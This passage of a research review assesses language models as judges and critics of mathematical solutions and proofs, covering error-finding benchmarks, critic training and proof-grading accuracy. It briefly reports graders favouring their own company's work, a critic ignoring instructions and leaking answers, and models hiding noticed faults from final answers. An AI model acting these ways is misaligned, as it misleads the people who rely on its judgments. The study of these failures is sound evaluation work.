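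Pandit and colleagues examined errors missed by ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open judge. On a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators pointed out that the two sides were equal at only one point, so their coefficients need not match. Similarly, *x*² and 2*x* − 1 are equal when *x* = 1, but they are not the same polynomial. Seed-OSS-36B marked the step correct and didn't mention the error.

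It also accepted a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that split the problem into cases and left one out. Both arguments leave something out, and a judge that checks each line for false statements can easily overlook an omission. This could be why chat models that scored respectably on ProcessBench did so badly here, although two examples are not enough to show it.

Models that are better at solving hard problems generally rank higher as judges, and Pandit and colleagues infer that a judge may need a basic level of solving skill. But most of the good solvers on this benchmark are also reasoning models, so the ranking can't separate the effect of solving skill from that of long reasoning.

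Scores also depend on how the task is worded. A judge can be asked to name the first error directly or to label every step, in which case the first step it marks wrong is taken as its answer. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on first errors from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but it lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6 and GPT-4.1's from 21.3 to 11.9. It may force a capable judge to look more closely but give a lenient one more chances to accept a wrong step. Because the choice of method can shift a score by about ten points in either direction, small differences between models mean little.

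### Effort, votes and a model's own work

Models judged solution steps more accurately when they reasoned longer. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased step-level balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5's score rose 12.3% in relative terms, which implies an increase from about 76 to 85.8.

Pandit and colleagues sampled up to 16 low-effort judgments from gpt-oss-20B and took the majority verdict on each step, but this barely changed the score. They suggest that checking steps is sequential work, so several rushed readings can't replace a careful one. Huang and colleagues argue more specifically that if each reading has only a small chance of catching an error, most readings will miss it, and so will the majority vote. Their method rejects a solution as soon as any reading finds a flaw. The eight votes did help QwQ-32B-Preview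 on ProcessBench, but its mistakes there went in both directions, and voting can cancel mistakes of that kind.

When Pandit and colleagues split the results by solver, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted correct steps more often in their own solutions. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. Its error-finding rate was also lowest on its own solutions, which the researchers connect with earlier findings that models have trouble correcting themselves. But GPT-5's error-finding rate was lowest on Gemini's solutions too. Gemini's errors may be subtle, in which case its low rate is not evidence that it has particular trouble finding its own errors.

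The researchers' comparison of correctly written steps with correctly labelled steps has the flaw described earlier, but their figures for Claude Sonnet 4 allow a rougher but more informative check. The model got only 6% of its own solutions entirely right. When it judged all 200 solutions, it accepted 98% of the correct ones and rejected 59% of the faulty ones. That is a balanced accuracy of 78%, or 56% after the correction for guessing.

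That figure is generous, because a rejection counts even if the judge objected to the wrong step. When asked for the first error, Claude correctly identified it in 26% of the faulty solutions and accepted 81% of the correct ones. On either measure, it judged olympiad solutions much better than it wrote them. Pandit and colleagues hope this means a judge can be less capable than the best solvers, but in their table GPT-5 was both the best judge and the model whose solutions were most often fully correct.

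### Scores since then

Newer models have not clearly raised the top score. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated the step-level test on GPT-5.4 with the original prompt and got 85.3, practically the same as GPT-5's 85.8. With their own longer prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 69.4.

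The new prompt may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.1), so these figures don't show that Google's models got worse. Under this prompt, the judge must report only defects that it can describe very specifically, which may make it less likely to flag a step that merely looks doubtful. This lowered GPT-5.4's score only slightly but could have lowered other models' scores more. The main weakness is still missed errors. About 82% of the steps that Opus 4.6 flagged were really wrong, but it flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps. Three copies of gpt-oss-120B that pooled their findings beat the Claude and Gemini models by up to 12 points. Majority voting had not produced such a gain, but pooling could keep an error that only one copy had found.

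A top score that stays at about 85 could mean that models have stopped getting better at judging, or that the labels are too inaccurate to show further progress. Huang and colleagues favour the second explanation, calling Hard2Verify unreliable for the strongest models because these models find real errors that the annotators missed. But the errors they counted come from a different benchmark of olympiad proofs, so it is unclear how many of Hard2Verify's labels are wrong.

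## Do reasoning models write more useful critiques?

A useful critique gives the right verdict on a solution, locates any error and explains it well enough for someone to fix it. Labels make the verdict and location easy to score, and first-error benchmarks use them to score both. The explanation is harder to score, and a critic can get the verdict and even the location right for a bad reason.

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes, apparently unintentionally, a critique that would get full marks on a benchmark but could mislead a solver who trusted it. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the first integer *x* and gets 4*x* + 12 = *y*². Step 2 then claims that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The researchers highlight this claim as the error, and their trained critic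 rejects the step on the grounds that *y* only has to be even. But the claim is true, because *x* is even, which forces *y* to be twice an odd number. (The step may still deserve to fail, because the solution never justifies it.) The critic's weaker condition would allow *y* = 4, which gives 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, a sum of odd numbers. The correct answer is 36, the sum of 6, 8, 10 and 12.

A critic can easily reach the right verdict without good reasons, by guessing or just comparing final answers. In *RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark of critiques, 26.0% of critiques had the right verdict but were of low quality.

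### Scoring a critique by the repair

Instead of grading the explanation, researchers can test whether it works. A model revises the solution in the light of the critique, and the critique's score depends on whether the revised solution is correct. *RealCritic* applies this method to eight reasoning tasks, with the critic writing the correction itself. It compares o1-mini with ordinary chat models in three settings:

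- **Another model's work.** o1-mini gained 15.6 points, and the chat models gained between 5.1 and 11.0.
- **Its own work.** o1-mini gained 3.3 points on average, while the chat models lost between 1.8 and 5.1.
- **Repeated rounds of critique and correction.** o1-mini again did better, and chat models could end up below the scores of their first answers.

o1-mini's average gain of 3.3 points from critiquing its own work comes from two tasks, ARC (school science) and College Math, where its first answers had scored unusually low. On GPQA and MMLU-STEM, two sets of science questions, self-critique lowered its score by 23 to 28 points. With swings that large, the average is a poor measure of whether o1-mini can criticise itself usefully.

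The result for other models' work is more convincing, but a critic that writes its own correction can simply solve the problem again. The researchers looked for this shortcut and found 98% compliance with the critique procedure, but a model can write a critique as instructed and still get its correction mostly from a fresh attempt. They also point out that the chat models were comparable to o1-mini at solving the problems directly, which would suggest that o1-mini's advantage came from critiquing. However, they were comparable partly because o1-mini's first scores on ARC and College Math were low.

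### Rewarding a critic for the repair

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model to criticise solutions that another copy wrote and revised. They did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model, and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model of the same size.

Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned each critic on about 10,000 critiques by a larger reasoning model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On AIME 2025 solutions, the chat model's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of problems solved after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. They take this as evidence that accurate verdicts do not necessarily help a solver. The chat model is a poor test of that, though, because it solved only 14.4% of these problems at the first attempt. A critic that rejected every solution would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming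 the usual mix of right and wrong solutions. The reasoning model is a better test because it solved about half. Its verdict accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, while the share solved after revision fell from 52.1% to 51.4%. The fine-tuned critics often pointed to an error but gave only vague advice or restated the problem.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning with two rewards:

total reward = verdict reward + λ × repair reward

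The verdict reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The repair reward applies only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution. The solver then writes eight revisions, and the reward is the share that reach the correct answer. If three of the eight do, and the repair reward's weight λ is 1, the critic earns 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. Because revisions take a lot of compute, training ran for 600 steps with λ at 0 (verdict reward only) and then for 300 steps with λ at 1.

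The table shows the percentage of problems solved after one round of critique and revision. The solver revised only the solutions the critic rejected.

| Critic | Chat model: AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Reasoning model: AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 67.6 | 77.7 |
| Same model, untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
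| Fine-tuned | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 73.5 | 80.4 |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 72.8 | 80.3 |

Without any training as a critic, the chat model wrote practically useless critiques of its own work, while the reasoning model's critiques raised its score by one to three points. This advantage for reasoning training is small. It is also uncertain, because the untrained reasoning critic scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 in this experiment but 52.1% in the preliminary one.

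The verdict reward produced most of the improvement. It could do this even if the critiques hardly changed, because a critic with better verdicts sends back more wrong solutions and leaves more right ones alone. The final stage, which introduced the repair reward, added another 2.7 to 4.3 points for the chat model, partly because it included 300 more training steps. When Tang and colleagues trained for those steps on the verdict reward alone, the scores were 19.6, 21.7 and 53.6, so the repair reward accounts for only 1.3 to 2.1 points. For the reasoning model, the final stage added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on the other two sets.

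Both critics also got better at locating errors, although no reward depended on location. On ProcessBench, average F1 rose from 68.8 to 77.1 for the reasoning model and from 49.7 to 68.0 for the chat model, which brought the chat model about level with the reasoning model before training. The chat model's critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during training, so it too ended up writing long reasoning traces. Length alone probably doesn't make critiques more useful. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a study of models that build web pages, longer critiques were associated with better repairs for a critic trained with the study's own method, but the link was weaker or irregular for critics trained towards other objectives.

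### Criticising the critique

Yang and colleagues began from a different complaint. The chat models they examined tended to repeat each step's own reasoning and then approve it. To teach a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to do better, they built about 4,500 example critiques with its 72-billion-parameter relative, using solutions whose steps people had already labelled:

1. The large model criticised one step at a time, with the whole solution in view.
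2. It then criticised its own critique, either by checking the step in a different way or by looking for flaws in what it had written.
3. The researchers kept a solution only if these second verdicts matched the human labels on every step.
4. The large model merged the two critiques into one continuous text, with pauses and second thoughts.

In the examples they kept, the first critique had wrongly approved 565 of 4,100 faulty steps, or about 14%, and the second had corrected all 565 judgments. The small model learned to imitate the merged critiques, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct first-error judgment. That reward didn't depend on the explanation, which may explain the even-integers critique.

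The table compares the resulting model with a reasoning model of the same size that did not have this training. The F1 scores are averages across six sets of first-error problems. The other columns show how many of 500 competition problems (MATH500) two chat models solved after revising their work.

| Critic | First-error F1 | Solved by 7B solver (%) | Solved by 72B solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
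| None | – | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.1 | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| The same model after both stages of training | 67.1 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 |

Imitation alone raised F1 from 34.1 to 54.1, and reinforcement learning added the rest of the gain. The specialised critic's lead over the reasoning model is only 3.7 points. It shrinks to 0.6 when each model takes a majority vote over eight attempts, and it disappears (63.5 against 63.4) when the reinforcement learning uses automatic labels instead of human ones. A reasoning model with no training as a critic was therefore nearly as good as a specialised critic at finding errors.

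The reasoning model also scored higher on repairs, but Yang and colleagues regard those scores as biased. Although they had told the model to stop at the first error and not to give a final answer, it often continued to the end and wrote the correct answer into its critique, where the solver could copy it. Its higher repair scores may therefore reflect its ability to solve problems more than its ability to explain what went wrong.

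Rewarding a critic for successful repairs would also reward it for leaking answers. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that leaked answers from their fine-tuning data, but they did so before leaking could increase the critic's reward.

### Would the solver have fixed it anyway?

A critique can get credit for a correction it didn't cause, even if it doesn't leak the answer. A strong solver may read "your solution is wrong", ignore the rest and solve the problem again. *ReCrit* (2026) describes two cases in which a user's criticism only asked the model to verify its reasoning, and the model found and fixed the error by itself. A model that readily changes its answers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

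The obvious control is to have the same solver revise the same faulty answers without feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) did this with 2,000 answers in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail, and write the feedback a user might give. Gemini 3 Flash then repaired 86.3% of the answers without feedback and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it.

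So the objection is reasonable, since a repair score of 95.6% would mostly measure what the strong solver could do alone. The strong solver had fewer failures left to fix, but feedback eliminated about two-thirds of them, compared with about three-fifths of the small model's. The experiment is limited as evidence about critics because Gemini 3 Flash may spot errors it made itself unusually easily, and because the feedback came from a model that already had the error's location.

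*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports a control with a critic that did have to find the faults, using WebShop, a simulated online shop in which a model has to buy the right product. Late in training, a second attempt guided by the critic raised the average reward by 7.54 points, while a fresh attempt without a critique raised it by 0.23 on the same token budget. The extra attempt therefore doesn't explain the gain, though a simple request to look again might have produced some of it.

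A good critique can also get a low repair score because the solver fails to use it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents solvers that do not fully incorporate external feedback, and the researchers could not explain this by the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data or the complexity of the reasoning. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) also reports that solvers sometimes fail to follow step-by-step critiques. Outside mathematics, recognizing a repair is also a problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected 205 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the planted error only when it had feedback. When asked to choose the better of the revisions made with and without feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed one just 54.6% of the time.

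*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes replacing the solver with a verifier that has a fixed budget. A critique counts against an answer only if the verifier confirms the claimed error. This removes the credit for re-solving the problem, but makes the method depend on how good the verifier is.

### Newer models on open-ended work

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including much stronger reasoning models than o1-mini, on 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten requirements, and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer met them. In one condition, models had up to five turns to improve their answers without guidance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Reasoning models usually did slightly better than chat models.

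In the other condition, the researchers told the model which requirements it had missed, and Claude Opus 4.1's score rose by 79.7 points to 98.4%. The near-perfect scores aren't surprising, since a list of unmet requirements is close to a marking scheme, but they do show that the models could make the changes. On their own, the models mostly failed to work out what was missing. This fits o1-mini's uneven results on its own work, and it suggests that the rechecking in reasoning traces does not amount to useful self-criticism on open-ended tasks. Mathematics may be different, as Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 did improve its own answers on AIME 2024.

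Reasoning models sometimes notice a fault but leave it out of their final answer, which doesn't help a user who sees only that answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models object to false premises in requests for recommendations. Seven reasoning models identified a faulty premise in their reasoning traces in about 24,600 responses in total, but in 27% of those they didn't identify it in the final answer.

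## How well do reasoning models grade written proofs?

Studies of critiques mostly use problems with a final answer, so that a program can check whether a repair worked. A program can't check a written proof this way. Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for example, asks the solver to prove that all the digits of certain numbers eventually exceed a given bound. Because the problem states the conclusion, an incorrect proof can end with the same sentence as a correct one.

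Even when a problem has a final answer, finding it may be a small part of the work. Problem 5 asks for which positive integers *k* the sum C(*n*, 0)ᵏ + C(*n*, 1)ᵏ + … + C(*n*, *n*)ᵏ is divisible by *n* + 1 for every *n*, where the C's are binomial coefficients. When *n* = 2, the sum is 2ᵏ + 2, which is divisible by 3 only if *k* is even. A few more trials suggest, correctly, that every even *k* works. But the trials only rule out odd *k*, and the hard part is proving that even *k* work for every *n*.

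Lean could check a written proof if someone first translated it into Lean's formal language. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) describe automatic translation as brittle, so a person or a language model still has to read the prose of most proofs.

### Early grades were far too generous

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave reasoning models all six USAMO problems within hours of their release, and later added newer models for a total of eleven. Each model attempted each problem four times. Two of the four human graders marked each solution independently. All four graders had been on a national olympiad team or in the last stage of selection for one. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum total of 42.

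The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, and seven of the eleven averaged 2.0 or less. The models' answers nearly always included a claim to have solved the problem.

The researchers then had three reasoning models grade the same solutions. Each grader received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded attempt. The table gives average totals out of 42 for some of the solvers.

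| Solver | Human graders | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the human graders did. It could not rank the solvers either. It put QwQ first, and across the eleven models the correlation between its totals and the human ones works out at only about 0.2.

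o4-mini was much closer, but it still gave twice as many points as people did. It also favoured models from its own company, giving OpenAI's solutions 41.3% more points than the human grades would justify. For example, it placed o1-pro above the May version of DeepSeek-R1, which had ten times as many points from the human graders.

This evidence gives some support to Shao and colleagues' complaint that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs. In early 2025, a reasoning model could grade proofs very poorly even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme.

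### Larger collections of graded proofs

Six problems are too few to measure a judge well. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) has over 5,000 proofs written by language models, each marked correct or incorrect by humans. GPT-5 was the best judge of these proofs. After fine-tuning on the corpus, a model with 8 billion parameters came close to GPT-5 and matched Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ma and colleagues wanted grades from 0 to 7 instead of simple verdicts. Their collection, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the May version of DeepSeek-R1, for 145 problems from six competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions. Five experts graded the proofs with these schemes, allowing for valid approaches that a scheme did not cover.

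One of the schemes covers a USAMO problem that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. The points are as follows:

- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case;
- 2 points for showing, by counting, that two related polynomials must lack the same power of *x*;
- 2 points for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row;
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and distinct.

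A proof that stops after the counting step gets at most 3 points, and a flaw in the final part limits the grade to 5.

Two or more experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The next table shows how often six models came within one point of the expert grade, depending on what they received besides the problem and the proof. The last two columns show how many points too high they graded on average.

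| Judge | Nothing else (%) | Reference solution (%) | Marking scheme (%) | Both (%) | Excess, nothing else | Excess, marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.0 | 50.4 | 39.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 33.5 | 30.3 | 68.5 | 66.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6 | 39.9 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| o4-mini | 49.5 | 61.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.5 | 57.0 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
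| o3 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

GPT-4o is the only model in this comparison without reasoning training. When the models were given a marking scheme, every reasoning model beat it by at least 18 points. Without one, DeepSeek-R1 was barely better than GPT-4o, while o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 were clearly better. One chat model is a limited basis for comparison, but reasoning models do appear to be better graders, by amounts that vary considerably.

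The unaided scores are worse than they look. Counts for the same proofs from Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, imply that experts gave about half of them 0 or 1. A judge that gave every proof 0 without reading it would therefore be within one point about half the time, as often as the best unaided model. (The unaided grades weren't useless, because they still tended to rank the three proofs of a problem in the right order.)

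Unaided grading was also hard on a third collection. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, built from 1,000 expert-graded proofs that Google DeepMind accumulated while preparing a model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The judge sees only a problem and a proof, and labels the proof correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The four classes are about equal in size, so guessing would score roughly 25%. The best judge, o3, scored 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.3%.

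### Accurate averages and unreliable grades

The same researchers report a seemingly far better result for ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and grading guidelines. They used it to grade 14 models that experts had already graded. Its average grade for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones.

Luong and colleagues point out that ProofAutoGrader has more to work with than a judge on IMO-GradingBench. They also point out that errors in single grades partly cancel when someone averages over 30 problems. This second effect can be very large. If a judge's errors are independent, the correlation between its averages and the true ones is roughly

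*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²/*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the models' true averages, *e* is the standard deviation of the error in a single grade, and *n* is the number of problems.

On the advanced problems, human graders gave the models averages ranging from 2.9% to 65.7% of the available points, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points out of 7. Suppose the judge's error on a single proof has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is enough to confuse a hopeless proof with a half-finished one. Averaged over 30 problems, the error's standard deviation falls to 2.5/√30, or about 0.46, and the correlation between the judge's averages and the human averages is 1.2/√(1.2² + 0.46²) ≈ 0.93. So a judge with very unreliable single grades could reach the reported figure. The correlation also wouldn't show whether the judge was uniformly generous, since a judge that added two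 points to every grade would have a correlation of 1.

The correlation was lower, at 0.87, across 170 of Google DeepMind's internal systems. The formula would predict a drop if those systems were closer in ability than the 14 models, which ranged from very weak to very strong.

ProofAutoGrader's results are therefore better evidence that a model can rank solvers than that it can judge whether a given proof is correct. Luong and colleagues found that it sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unconventional solutions. They recommend human verification whenever an individual grade matters.

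### What a reference solution adds

A reference solution saves the judge from having to solve the problem. Ma and colleagues found evidence that it also helps the judge tell how far a proof has got. They compared o3's unaided grades with those it gave when it had both the reference and the marking scheme. Without help, it gave poor proofs (0 to 2 points from the experts) an average of 1.7 points too many. For good proofs (5 to 7 points), its aided grades were higher than its unaided ones by an average of 0.8 points. The unaided grades bunched towards the middle, as they might if a reader could follow each line but didn't know which part of the problem was hard. In the polynomial problem, such a reader might think a fluent proof of the counting step was nearly complete.

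The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. A solution shows one way to solve a problem, while a scheme also lists the points for each part and which gaps are fatal. Some of this gain came from using the same schemes as the experts, though, rather than from judging the mathematics better. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its agreement with the experts fell.

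Several results suggest that a reference solution helps only if the judge is already fairly capable. In the table, the reference alone raised o3's score by 16 points but did not help DeepSeek-R1. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 graded the USAMO attempts badly even though they had both a solution and a grading scheme.

However, a capable judge does not have to be large. For *QED-Nano* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues needed a fast proof judge to provide rewards during training. In their preliminary tests with marking schemes, gpt-oss-20B did nearly as well as gpt-oss-120B, while the Qwen3 models they tried could not reliably apply every item in a scheme.

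Giving the grader only the final answer may also help. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, had gpt-oss-120B compare each solution's final answer with the known one, then check whether the argument was complete. This procedure graded 93.5% of 200 solutions correctly. The figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers examined only the solutions on which the procedure and GPT-5.4 disagreed, and so would have missed errors common to both. They chose problems with final answers partly because they thought judging open-ended proofs reliably was too expensive at scale.

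### Passing and failing proofs

Grayzel tested whether cheap judges could replace expensive ones when all had a reference solution. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, and a proof passed if its human grade was 6 or 7. The judges saw no marking scheme for the problem and could only give grades of 0, 1, 6 or 7.

On a sample of 200 proofs, gpt-oss-120B matched the human pass-or-fail grade on 87.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. Failing every proof would have matched on 71.5%, the share that received a failing human grade.

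The small lead of gpt-oss-120B means little. Its 87.5% was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%, and the two expensive models had only one run each. Grayzel claims only that it is not more than five points worse than they are. The price difference is much clearer. Grading the 200 proofs cost $0.32 with gpt-oss-120B and $32.45 with Opus.

The three cheap judges then graded all 1,000 proofs, 341 of which should have passed. The table also includes two ways of combining the judges. The true negative rates and balanced accuracies are calculated from the published counts. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that should have passed.

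| Judge | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Raw agreement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.9 | 81.8 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2 | 90.4 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 81.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.3 | 72.2 | 83.8 | 80.1 | 64.0 |
| Accept if two of three accept | 91.2 | 83.8 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.4 |
| Accept only if all three accept | 77.7 | 93.2 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Fail everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 65.9 | – |

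The unanimous rule accepted 310 proofs, but human graders had failed 45 of them, or about one in seven. Most of the 45 were near misses, with 32 receiving a human grade of 4 or 5. The judges could not give those grades, so for these proofs they had to choose between 1 and 6. The other 13, around 4% of the accepted proofs, had more serious faults.

Precision also depends on how many of the proofs are good. If only 10% were, as might happen with a weak solver or very hard problems, and the judges' TPR and TNR stayed the same, about 44% of the proofs they accepted unanimously would be wrong.

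Some of the disputed cases may be matters of opinion. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 grade 40 of the proofs on which the judges' unanimous verdict and the human grade differed, without showing it the verdict or the grade. Its grade matched the human grade on 22 proofs and the judges' verdict on 18. The result often depended on a technical point, such as whether an olympiad solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

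### Judging without a reference

For research or a new problem, there may be no reference solution to give the judge. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested judges without one in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), using ProofBench, IMO-GradingBench and ProofArena. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

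The best judges were fairly accurate even without a reference, but the small models were clearly less accurate. Almost all of the difference came from leniency. On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The small models also changed their verdicts more often when they judged the same proof three times.

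Naik and colleagues describe two ways in which gpt-oss-120B accepted bad proofs. In one case, it repeated the proof's invalid combination of inequalities and approved the proof. In another, it supplied an argument missing from the proof, then passed the proof as if the argument had been there. A good solver may be particularly prone to the second mistake, since it can often complete an unfinished proof. One of the prompts the researchers developed uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then fail it if the repair was more than trivial.

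A reference solution could plausibly reduce both mistakes, because the judge can compare the doubtful step with a sound argument. Grayzel suggests that this is why cheap judges trailed by about 10% in Naik and colleagues' tests but not in his own. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because they used different models and prompts, and Naik and colleagues counted a proof as correct on ProofBench and IMO-GradingBench only if it had all 7 points.

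Prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model. A strict prompt that required step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27%, because it made the model reject many correct proofs. The researchers suspect that a judge checking step by step can miss how a later part of a proof resolves an apparent problem in an earlier one.

### Several readings of the same proof

A judge can grade the same proof differently from one run to the next, so one remedy is to run it several times. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on each ProofBench proof, giving it the reference and the marking scheme. The table compares ways of combining the five grades. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge and the experts put all of a problem's proofs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

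| Grade used | Within one point of experts (%) | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One run, on average | 75.5 | 0.51 |
| Best of the five runs | 77.1 | 0.54 |
| Mean of five | 69.7 | 0.58 |
| Median of five | 77.7 | 0.54 |

Taking the mean of the five runs improved the ranking but put fewer grades within one point of the expert grade. Suppose the expert grade is 0 and the five runs give 0, 0, 1, 1 and 6. The mean is 1.6, more than a point off because of one bad run, while the median is 1. Ma and colleagues chose the median for their final grader, ProofGrader. The gain over a single run is modest, and even with five runs, o3 fell well short of the 87.5% agreement between experts.

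When the judge gives a verdict instead of a grade, the choice is between a majority vote and a stricter rule. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule, which rejects a solution if any reading finds a flaw, is the same as requiring unanimous acceptance. Grayzel applied both rules to three runs of the same model on the 200-proof sample:

- For gpt-oss-120B, average agreement with human verdicts was 85.1% for a single run, 84.7% for a majority vote and 88.8% for unanimous acceptance.
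- For Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 81.0%, 82.4% and 84.9%.
- For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already strict, they were 88.1%, 90.1% and 89.5%.

The two more lenient judges gained the most from unanimity, as Huang and colleagues' argument against majority voting would predict.

Requiring unanimity causes more good proofs to be rejected. These figures only partly reflect that, because most of the proofs were bad, which favors a stricter judge. On the full benchmark, a majority vote of the three different judges had a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 85.4% for the unanimous rule. If the TPR and TNR of both rules stayed the same, the majority vote would also have higher raw agreement once more than about 41% of the proofs were good. The unanimous rule was even stricter on ProofBench, where its precision was 88.7% but it accepted only 58.5% of the good proofs.

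Adding more judges also helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On the full benchmark, all three judges accepted 45 of the 659 bad proofs. Their separate error rates imply that this number would have been only about 3 if they had erred independently. Near misses, which could fool any of them, probably account for much of the excess.

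A compromise is to vary the instructions and set the threshold somewhere between a majority and unanimity. Naik and colleagues made 12 calls to a model for each proof, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, such as checking how the proof uses theorems. They accepted a proof if at least eight calls accepted it. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which repeated verdicts all agreed from 76.8% to 92.0%. They had tuned the prompts on a different model, gpt-oss-120B, and a different collection of proofs, so the improvement carried over to a model and proofs that weren't used in the tuning.

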